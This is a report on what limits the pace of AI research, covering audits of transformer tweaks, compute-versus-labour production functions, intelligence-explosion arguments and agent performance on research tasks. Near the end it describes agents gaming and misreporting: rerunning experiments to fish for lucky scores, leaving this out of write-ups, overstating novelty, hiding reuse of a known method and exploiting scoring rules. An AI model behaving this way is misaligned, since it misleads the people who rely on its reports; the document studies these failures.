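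Researchers still disagreed about the size of Muon's benefit after labs adopted it. The SmolLM3 team rejected Muon the same year. The Stanford study that found its advantage shrinking with model size, and the reply that attributed this finding to poor tuning, both appeared after Kimi K2. Theoretical understanding is further behind. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes the optimizer as increasingly used, but examines basic questions about how its training dynamics differ from those of ordinary gradient descent.

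Moonshot only needed to know whether Muon helped its own models with its own settings, which is a narrower question than whether Muon is generally better and by how much.

### Audits of published techniques

Most proposed improvements never attract this much attention. Researchers can assess them with an audit, which retests many techniques in the same software under the same conditions. The Stanford comparison of optimizers was one such audit.

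Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 changes to the transformer. They held the hyperparameters constant and kept each model roughly equal to a 223-million-parameter baseline in either parameters or computation. Most changes gave no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly minor adjustments, changes that made the model larger or slower, or techniques that had been developed in the same codebase the team used for its tests. The success of the last group suggests that whether a technique works can depend on software details that papers don't describe.

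To test other explanations, the researchers asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and the six who replied all confirmed it was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still well above the baseline's 2.182.

Several of the changes that did well in that audit stayed in use. The audit's baseline model had a final loss of 1.838. SwiGLU, a change to the feed-forward network, lowered it to 1.789, and RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization, lowered it to 1.821 and sped up training. Five years later, both were part of the standard baseline in a new audit by researchers at Tencent.

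*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 newer modifications (20 counting the baseline) on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, using 23 billion tokens per run. It compared average scores on 12 benchmarks and estimated noise from three baseline runs with different random seeds. At the 5 percent significance level, six modifications helped, six hurt and seven made no detectable difference.

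However, if all 19 had been useless, there would still have been a 62 percent chance of at least one passing by luck. Only two improvements passed a stricter threshold that allowed for this. Softpick, which changes how attention weights are calculated, gained 0.9 points, and HybridNorm gained 0.7.

HybridNorm combines pre-norm attention with post-norm feed-forward networks. At 3 billion parameters, its training diverged at nearly the same point with all three seeds, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the known instability of post-norm in deep models. Softpick still helped at that size but dropped from first place to sixth. All seven promising modifications that finished training at that size beat the baseline, so the direction of an effect carried over better than the ranking did.

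The evidence for Softpick is also weaker than the stricter test suggests. Comparing three Softpick runs directly with three baseline runs gave a p-value of 0.0053. Multiplying by 19 to correct for the number of modifications raises it to 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

An audit can be unfair to the techniques it tests. Zhao and colleagues used the same settings for every modification, and those settings may have suited the baseline best. Their software also couldn't support the full version of HyperConnections, a design whose inventors had reported gains in a far larger model. The partial version scored 2 points below the baseline and diverged at the audit's larger model size, but this gives little evidence about whether the full version works.

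Whether a technique appears to work also depends on the measure used. Replacing the usual attention weights with a simpler function, the sigmoid, raised the loss by only 2.4 percent but lowered the average score by 16 points. An audit based only on loss would have badly understated the damage, although models with similar loss usually have similar abilities.

### What faster experiments would change

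Weak baselines are the obstacle that faster experiments could reduce most directly, because a team would have time to tune both its own method and the rival. Faster tuning would also have helped Kaplan's team. Poor tuning had distorted the team's scaling trend, since Porian and colleagues found that a shorter warmup and better-tuned settings lowered the loss considerably at small scales but only marginally at larger ones.

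A lack of compute only partly explains the missing replications. The largest compute budget in Porian's comparison was about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 18 hours on one H100. Chips were slower in 2020, but any laboratory training a model like GPT-3, which took about 10,000 times as much compute, had enough for such runs. It seems that nobody with enough compute thought the question worth reopening. The main part of the Tencent audit checked techniques from the previous six years in 26 runs of about 16 hours each, or 17 days in total on a single eight-chip machine. Faster runs make replication easier, but someone still has to choose to do it and have the necessary data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which tried to replicate part of Hoffmann's analysis, had to reconstruct some of the original data. It then disputed the published confidence intervals.

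Researchers take longer to agree on whether a technique works when its effect appears only in large or deep models. Faster small experiments would have helped with normalization, because the difference in tuning difficulty already appeared at 4 million parameters. But Moonshot couldn't have learned from small experiments what would go wrong in a trillion-parameter run. Answering questions like that sooner would require faster or cheaper large runs.

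Secrecy forces outsiders to repeat others' work. Kim and colleagues point out that Gemma 2, from Google, and OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, had both normalized the output of each block without much explanation of why it helped. OLMo 2's developers publish their code and data, so they were hardly concealing the reason deliberately. Faster experiments could help outsiders rediscover such improvements sooner, but outsiders still wouldn't know which ideas companies had tried and abandoned, so they would repeat many of the failures too.

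Fashion affects which questions researchers ask. Interest in Muon led researchers to test it at large scale within months and has since led to many variants, including NorMuon and *Monarch-Muon* (2026). By contrast, once most developers had switched from post-norm to pre-norm, they built their standard settings around pre-norm, which put post-norm and any other alternative at a disadvantage.

Faster experiments wouldn't prevent false positives by themselves, and they could produce more of them. If researchers tested 100 useless ideas instead of 19, the chance of at least one apparent success at the 5 percent level would rise from 62 to over 99 percent. The field would agree sooner on whether a technique works only if researchers spent part of the time they saved on rechecking apparent successes.

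## How the supply of computing power limits the pace of research

AI tools that write code and analyse results could speed up research, but they shorten only the part of the loop in which people are working. Suppose one pass takes five days: two for choosing an experiment, writing the code and interpreting the result, and three for queueing and training. If AI did all the human work instantly, the loop would still take three days, so it would run only 1.7 times as fast. If human work takes up a share h of the loop and becomes s times as fast, then

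speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − h + h/s)

The same improvement in human work has very different effects on different experiments, as three invented loops show:

| Human work | Queue and training | Speed-up if human work is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if human work is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 10 minutes | 5.9× | 13× |
| 2 days | 3 days | 1.6× | 1.7× |
| 20 days | 90 days | 1.2× | 1.2× |

### What parallel runs change

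Few researchers sit idle for three days while a model trains. With two days of human work per loop, one person can keep two or three projects going and finish a loop every two days instead of every five. A team's output then depends on whether it runs out of people or chips first:

loops per day = the smaller of (researchers ÷ human days per loop) and (machines ÷ machine-days per loop)

Suppose ten researchers share ten eight-GPU machines, and each experiment loop takes a day and a half of training on one machine, as in the SmolLM3 team's standard test. The researchers can handle 5 loops a day and the machines 6.7. If AI made the human work ten times as fast, the researchers could prepare 50 loops a day, but the machines would still complete only 6.7, a third more than the original output. Any further experiments would wait in the queue.

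Parallel runs help less when each experiment builds on the one before, as the SmolLM3 team's did. With enough machines, a team with five changes to test could train all 32 combinations at once and finish in a day and a half instead of more than a week, using about five times the compute. But the team would have to think of all five changes in advance, which it can't do if the idea for each experiment comes from the result of the last one.

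### How much compute goes to experiments

Final training runs take a small part of what developers spend on computing for research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, compared three companies' total spending with the estimated cost of training the models they released. The OpenAI figures are Epoch AI's estimates for 2024. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

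| Developer | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Other R&D compute for each dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

The remainder paid for experiments, but also for generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never released. The shares measure spending rather than FLOP. Research jobs lose more chip time than final runs to failures, debugging and gaps between runs, so their share of FLOP is smaller than their share of spending. The cost of the final runs is uncertain because Denain and Wu had to assume the chips' utilisation and hourly price. MiniMax's higher share depends largely on its Hailuo video models, without which the estimate falls to about 12 percent.

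Both Chinese developers spent several times as much on other research computing as on final training runs, even though a company that can copy its rivals' ideas should need fewer experiments of its own. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that this suggests borrowed ideas don't replace experiments, and that such ideas are unlikely to make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a company that instantly understood a competitor's new method would have to train a model with it, which might take three months, while the competitor pulled further ahead.

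### Two formulas for combining labour and compute

To estimate how much faster research would go with better researchers and the same chips, economists use a production function, a formula for the output that a combination of inputs yields. Here the output Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, L is research labour and K is experiment compute, each set to 1 at its present level. The simplest version is called Cobb–Douglas:

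Y = L^α × K^(1−α)

If labour and compute have equal weights (α = 0.5), doubling the pace of progress without extra compute takes four times the labour, and ten times the labour gives 3.2 times the progress. Other weights are defensible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a labour weight of 0.7, roughly labour's share of American research and development spending, and at that weight doubling the pace takes 2.7 times the labour. In a July 2026 note for METR, which evaluates AI systems, Thomas Kwa cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's weight of 0.55, at which doubling takes 3.5 times the labour.

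These estimates treat an increase in labour as the same number of people working faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) defines a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" as help equivalent to every technical employee doing four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Hiring four times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate and some of the work can't be divided.

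In the Cobb–Douglas formula, extra labour always helps, so no shortage of chips ever stops progress from accelerating. A more general formula, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), allows for a limit:

Y = [α × L^ρ + (1 − α) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The constant ρ describes how easily labour can replace compute, and the formula turns into Cobb–Douglas as ρ approaches zero. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and what remains is Y = (1 − α)^(1/ρ) × K. With equal weights and fixed compute, the ceiling is therefore 2^(−1/ρ). The table shows the pace of progress for several amounts of labour:

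| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 2.4× | 3.9× | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 10× | 32× |
| 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | 3.2× | 10× | 32× | no limit |

The first column varies by less than a factor of two, while the last ranges from 2 to infinity. Modest increases in labour will therefore provide little evidence of where the ceiling is.

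### Davidson's case that compute may not bind

The ceiling matters most to forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without needing more hardware. Epoch AI argued that a compute shortage could soon stop this acceleration, citing an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to ρ = −0.4. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson accepts that this is the best objection to one, but argues that compute constrains AI research less than machinery constrains a factory.

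Some of Davidson's reasons concern the economic estimates of ρ, which range from −1.2 to −0.15. These estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while automated research could raise labour by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company instead of the median one. Over longer periods, firms reorganise to use whichever input is plentiful, and estimates of ρ move closer to zero. A factory may need years to reorganise, but fast AI workers might need days or weeks.

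A lab with abundant labour could get more from a fixed supply of computing power by designing better experiments, stopping hopeless runs early, making its software more efficient and working with smaller models. Better algorithms also allow more experiments on the same hardware. If training a model to a given level takes half as much compute as before, a lab can run twice as many experiments at that level.

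A sceptic can object that experiments at a fixed level are the wrong thing to count. If researchers learn mainly from runs close to the size of the largest ones, say those using 1 percent of a lab's compute, then better algorithms don't help, because the largest runs become more advanced too. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that are ever smaller relative to the largest runs. Davidson also points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world has enough compute to run has fallen over the past decade, since the largest runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI chips. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

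Neither reply settles the matter. MiniMax's hybrid attention looked as good as full attention in small models but lost some reasoning ability in larger ones, so extrapolating from small models can miss important problems. The second reply assumes that steady progress reflects a steady supply of useful experiments. But Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the efficiency gains up to 2023 may have come from a few older ideas that became more valuable as training runs grew. If so, progress could have looked steady even if researchers were learning less from new large experiments.

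A commenter on Davidson's post raised a different problem for both sides, which is that the ceiling in the CES formula depends on the starting point. Starting from a world with today's chips and a single researcher who thinks ten times as slowly as a normal employee, someone could use the same formula to conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about four times as fast as that researcher alone, which is absurd. Using equal weights means assuming that labour and compute are equally scarce now. With ρ = −0.4, a labour weight of 0.7 raises the ceiling from 5.7 to 20, and a weight of 0.3 lowers it to 2.4.

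Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, partly because abundant labour could improve so much that a maximum speed-up below ten seems implausible to him. He expects the exact value within that range to matter little until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. By the formula, however, the speed-ups at the two ends of the range already differ threefold at 1,000 times the labour. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 percent. Such an explosion would raise effective training compute by at least five orders of magnitude within a year, without new hardware. He presents these estimates as tentative judgements, informed by conversations with AI researchers.

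### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the manufacturing figures with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is related to ρ by ρ = 1 − 1/σ. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, and there is a ceiling only if they are complements.

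Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies respond to prices. When chips become cheaper relative to staff, a company buys more computing per employee, and it buys much more if computing can easily replace people. They therefore measured how strongly the ratio of research compute to employees rose with the ratio of wages to the cost of computation. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes ρ about 0.6, so compute would impose no ceiling.

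A second version of the analysis assumes that experiments have to grow with the frontier. It measures the useful input as the number of near-frontier experiments rather than FLOP, and takes this number to be proportional to research compute divided by the compute used for final training. The estimate of σ dropped to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more large experiments. The two results differ because computation became much cheaper relative to wages, while the cost of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages.

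The difference decides whether progress can feed on itself. Whitfill and Wu write the rate of improvement in algorithms as

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms, F is the combined research input from labour and compute, θ is a constant, φ describes how past progress affects the next improvement, and λ allows for efforts that duplicate each other. If σ is above 1, AI labour can keep raising F, and growth becomes explosive when φ + λ is greater than 1, which they consider plausible. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps F, and explosive growth requires φ alone to be greater than 1. Ideas would then have to get easier to find fast enough for progress to explode even with a constant number of human researchers, which they think unlikely.

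The data can't show which version is right, because there are only 27 observations, many of the wages are estimates from job postings and similar sources, and the companies' research compute is mostly secret. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't affect σ as long as it stays constant, but a constant fraction also means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Denain and Wu's later figures suggest a very different split, although the categories may not match, and they include no history that could be used to test whether the split was constant.

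More recent theory hasn't resolved the question either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that experiment compute could be a strong complement to labour and therefore a bottleneck, but leaves a full account of compute's role to future research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, provides direct evidence from inside a leading developer. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

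METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's unreleased models affect the result. An earlier estimate was about 1.7, and public models alone could suggest a single jump rather than a lasting acceleration.

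METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps 80 percent, but called this judgement very uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on their own.

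Readers can't check METR's central conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Ben Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind that finding, which would help in assessing compute limits, isn't public. The scores also come from well-specified tasks, and progress on messier work may have been slower.

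### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if overall progress doubled while compute grew at its old rate, research labour must have sped up by much more than a factor of two.

Capability depends on both training compute and better methods. If the two contributed equally to past progress and compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If methods contributed two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra gives the same range, then widens it to between two and three because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. In a Cobb–Douglas model with equal weights, the labour speed-up is the square of the methods speed-up, or four- to ninefold.

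The result depends on which production function is right:

| Model | Labour needed for methods to improve 2× as fast | 3× as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Cobb–Douglas, labour weight 0.7 | 2.7× | 4.8× |
| Cobb–Douglas, labour weight 0.55 | 3.5× | 7.4× |
| Cobb–Douglas, equal weights | 4× | 9× |
| CES, equal weights, ρ = −0.2 | 4.5× | 12× |
| CES, equal weights, ρ = −0.4 | 5.2× | 22× |
| CES, equal weights, ρ = −1 | unlimited | impossible |

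If methods are improving two to three times as fast because of AI, compute can't be as strict a bottleneck as the last row implies. A milder bottleneck is possible, but researchers would have to be even faster to produce that speedup. The calculation also assumes that experiment compute stayed on its old trend. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as that trend implied, the equal-weights Cobb–Douglas estimate would fall by half, to between 2 and 4.5.

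Cotra suspects the true speed-up is now about tenfold. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so each new gain takes more work, and labour has to keep accelerating just to hold progress at its new rate. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a roughly twelvefold speed-up from internal models, which fits this estimate. But self-reports are weak evidence. In an earlier METR study, open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down by about 20 percent.

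Kwa's estimate, based on the amount of code merged, was much lower. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, a Cobb–Douglas model gives a labour speed-up of √8, or about 2.8. With Greenblatt's weights, that would make research and development 1.8 times as fast. Kwa notes that help with other tasks would raise the figure, while more verbose or barely useful code would lower it. Kwa's estimate also covers an earlier period than Cotra's, so both may be roughly right, but the difference shows how uncertain the labour speed-up is.

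The supply of compute grows about threefold a year, by Kwa's estimate. If compute has a weight of 0.45, this growth alone raises the combined research input 1.6-fold a year. A developer can therefore keep accelerating for some time even if chips are the scarcer input, as long as it can keep buying them.

### What a delayed frontier run costs

Forecasters expect Anthropic's six-week delay in starting its next pretraining run to have little effect on the pace of research, even though pretraining runs are the largest experiments a developer does. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research and development continues during the delay, so Anthropic can keep improving its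 methods with its existing models and use the improved methods in the postponed run.

This estimate comes from a forecasting model, not a measurement. It will be too low if researchers need frontier runs to learn things they can't learn from smaller experiments, as in the near-frontier objection to Davidson.

The same model gives much larger effects for a rule that makes developers wait before using new AI systems for research. Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026)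 uses the project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are longer than the waits because the rule slows research after every new model, while postponing a training run causes a delay only once. They are only two to three times as long because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

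## What AI agents achieve when feedback is fast

How much AI can speed up research depends partly on which steps of the research loop it can carry out. The most direct evidence comes from agents, which are language models that edit files, run programs and use the results to choose their next step. Agents can already outperform skilled people at improving a metric that a program measures within minutes. They do much worse when they have to find a new training method through slow, noisy experiments.

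### Speeding up training code

Anthropic gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible. The rewritten code must pass the same correctness checks as the original. The agent changes the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic reports an average speed-up of about 3-fold for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52-fold for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a 4-fold speed-up.

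These figures depend on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as the gain in a real training run. Comparing models on the same task is more informative. Mythos Preview's code ran about 17 times as fast as the code Opus 4 had produced 11 months earlier. The comparison with people doesn't show how much a person would speed up the code in a week.

The task suits agents unusually well. Timing a program is quick and gives nearly the same result each time, so an agent can tell immediately whether a rewrite helped. The checks catch rewrites that make the code faster by breaking it.

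In *RE-Bench*, an older set of tests, agents and 61 human experts attempted the same machine learning research tasks, and which group scored higher depended on the time available. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. Those agents used models from 2024, so the point at which experts overtake agents has probably changed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

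### Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest in which Muon first appeared, allows a comparison with a longer human effort. On its main track, contributors compete to train a model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, in the least time. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 86 seconds, a 31-fold speed-up.

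Most of that speed-up came from fairly simple changes. For example, adopting a newly released software library for attention made training 30 percent faster. Simple and moderately difficult changes together made training roughly 21 times faster, and deeper ideas added a further factor of 1.5. Techniques that contestants took directly from papers or libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, techniques they adapted a factor of 3.0, and new inventions a factor of 1.6. Much of the contest therefore consists of finding a known technique and getting it to work in this program.

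The official history credits an AI agent, alongside a human, with four of the records:

| Record | Agent | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Better division of work between chips, and control over connections that skip layers |
| 60 | Locus | Several steps of the loss calculation combined into one GPU program |
| 69 | Aster | More efficient memory access in GPU code |
| 72 | Station | A higher minimum learning rate, and shorter passages of text for part of training |

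Station also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that human contestants had missed for months. All four records were real improvements, but none came from a deep new idea. The same is true of many recent human records, so four cases are too few to conclude that agents' ideas are shallower than people's.

The record list also doesn't show how many attempts failed, how closely people directed the agents or how much computing the agents used. Starting an agent from the latest record stops it from copying a later solution, but its model may already have learned relevant ideas from papers or the contest's public code. Success with a 124-million-parameter model may not carry over to frontier models, although Muon's did.

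### Five-minute experiments in autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, built autoresearch to let an agent run small training experiments unattended. A person writes instructions in plain English, and the agent then repeats a loop, which Data Science Dojo's *Karpathy autoresearch explained* sets out in five steps:

1. The agent reads the instructions and the whole training program, which is about 630 lines long.
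2. It picks a change and edits the program. It may alter the architecture, the optimizer, the batch size or any other setting, but not the code that prepares the data and measures the result.
3. It trains the model for five minutes.
4. It reads the loss on held-out text and the peak memory use.
5. If the loss has fallen, it saves the change as the new starting point. Otherwise it restores the previous version, and in either case it begins again.

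The fixed running time makes very different changes comparable. A larger model learns more from each token but gets through fewer tokens in five minutes, so it does better only if the extra learning per token outweighs the loss of tokens on that hardware. The program measures loss in bits per byte of text, which also allows fair comparisons between tokenizers. Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* emphasises how much this simplifies the agent's job. At 12 runs an hour, an agent on one chip can test 96 changes in eight hours.

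*An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes Karpathy as saying that the agents' work was not yet novel, ground-breaking research but that the improvements were real. These included adjustments to AdamW's constants and an extra scaling factor in the attention layers. He also found the agents hesitant about open-ended ideas.

The successful changes also included new random seeds, which points to a weakness in the rule for keeping changes. Suppose an agent makes 96 edits overnight, none of them has any real effect, and each run still varies by chance. The first edit has a one-in-two chance of beating the baseline, the second a one-in-three chance of beating both earlier runs, and so on. The expected number of edits the agent keeps is

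1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/97 ≈ 4.2

The best run would look about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. A real gain can be larger than that, but the agent has to rerun a promising change to check whether its gain is real. The usual rule for comparing two methods requires about 16 runs of each to detect a gain of one standard deviation. At five minutes per run, those 32 runs take 2 hours and 40 minutes on one chip, so careful checking is practical. An agent that follows the simple loop won't do these reruns unless instructed to.

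With five-minute runs, the agent will also discard any technique that pays off only in longer training or larger models.

### An open problem with a score

In the speed test, the speedrun and autoresearch, agents start from a program that already works. Anthropic gave agents a more open task in its weak-to-strong supervision project, which tests how well a weaker model can train a stronger one. The problem is a small-scale stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

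The weak teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and the student a Qwen model with four billion, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. Anthropic scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the student's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scored 60 percent and the best possible score were 80, a student that recovered 23 percent of the gap between them would score 64.6, and one that recovered 97 percent would score 79.4.

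Two researchers spent seven days on four promising methods from earlier studies and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, each copy had its own working environment and a deliberately vague starting direction, and all of them shared a forum and a server that scored their results. They chose and designed their own experiments and recovered 97 percent of the gap on a chat dataset. The project took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in model use and training, or $22 per agent-hour.

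The agents spent 800 hours on it, about seven times the 112 hours that two people put in when working eight hours a day for a week. But 800 hours of expert human work would normally cost far more than $18,000, and would take two people more than seven weeks at that pace.

More seriously, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which the agents sometimes exploited in ways nobody had anticipated. Anthropic concludes that designing evaluations is replacing proposing and testing ideas as the main bottleneck in such research. An agent that runs hundreds of experiments to improve the same score will find methods that suit those models and data, whether or not they work elsewhere.

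Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a follow-up from August 2026, had more success with transfer. Claude trained small models to behave better on public benchmarks of faults such as deception and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. For deception, the best method also worked on a model with nine billion parameters, 4.5 times as many as the original, and in a separate audit that used longer conversations. The agents' best ideas outperformed the average idea from experienced researchers, although comparing a best with an average favours the agents. The larger model is still small, so the result shows that agents can find methods that still work after a modest increase in scale, but not that they could have fixed the same faults in a frontier model.

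### Rediscovering a published method

InnovationEval, from Epoch AI, tests whether an agent can discover a training method as good as one people recently published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first version, in which the human benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours to find a new post-training method that beat a strong existing one. The agents had to do everything themselves, from coming up with the idea to analysing the results and deciding when to stop.

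Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of that gain, but it also made training much slower. At equal training times, the legitimate part of its improvement was only 15 percent of SDPO's, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods available to Sol. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement.

Both agents also reported inflated results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a higher score. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and only for some measures. Sol left them out of its write-up. Both agents also presented their methods as newer and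 more useful than they were. Owen and Bye couldn't tell how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. A person would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time that agents save.

More recent models had probably seen the SDPO paper during training, so Owen and Bye tested whether knowing the method was enough to match the paper's result. GPT-6 Astra partially reimplemented SDPO and got the highest score of any agent. It did not acknowledge that it was using SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several experiments gave negative results. In a separate test, Fable 5 was given the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

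Agents are already good at reproducing published work when they have the original code and data. Anthropic reports that success on CORE-Bench, which tests this, rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. Rebuilding a method from its description also requires agents to fill in missing details and work out whether a bad result comes from the idea or from a mistake in the code.

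InnovationEval sets a high standard because it compares agents with SDPO, which researchers published because it worked. Many human projects use thousands of GPU-hours without finding anything comparable. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same baseline and budget. The test also covers only one paper so far. However, these limits don't explain why agents that knew the method still failed to match it, or account for the misleading reports.

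*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* likewise found, in two case studies, that agents could do the engineering but struggled with other critical parts of research.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

Benchmarks leave out much of what researchers ask agents to do in their daily work. OpenAI has tried to measure this by estimating how often agents complete researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the November figures:

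| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Part of the rise could come from better choices of task, since researchers may have changed what they delegate as they learned what agents can do. The task lengths are also estimates. In OpenAI's earlier September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the analysis left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Many of the successes in that report were not unaided. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks.

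Success varied more by type of work than between these two lengths. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

In its September report, OpenAI sorted agents' work using the list of more than sixty research tasks in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The tasks fall into six groups: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Epoch AI made the list because measures such as task time horizon cover only part of a researcher's job. By August, agents were doing more of every kind of work than in January, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share of the text they produced.

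Anthropic has published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that this share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. The measure weights tasks by the human time they take and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's success rates.

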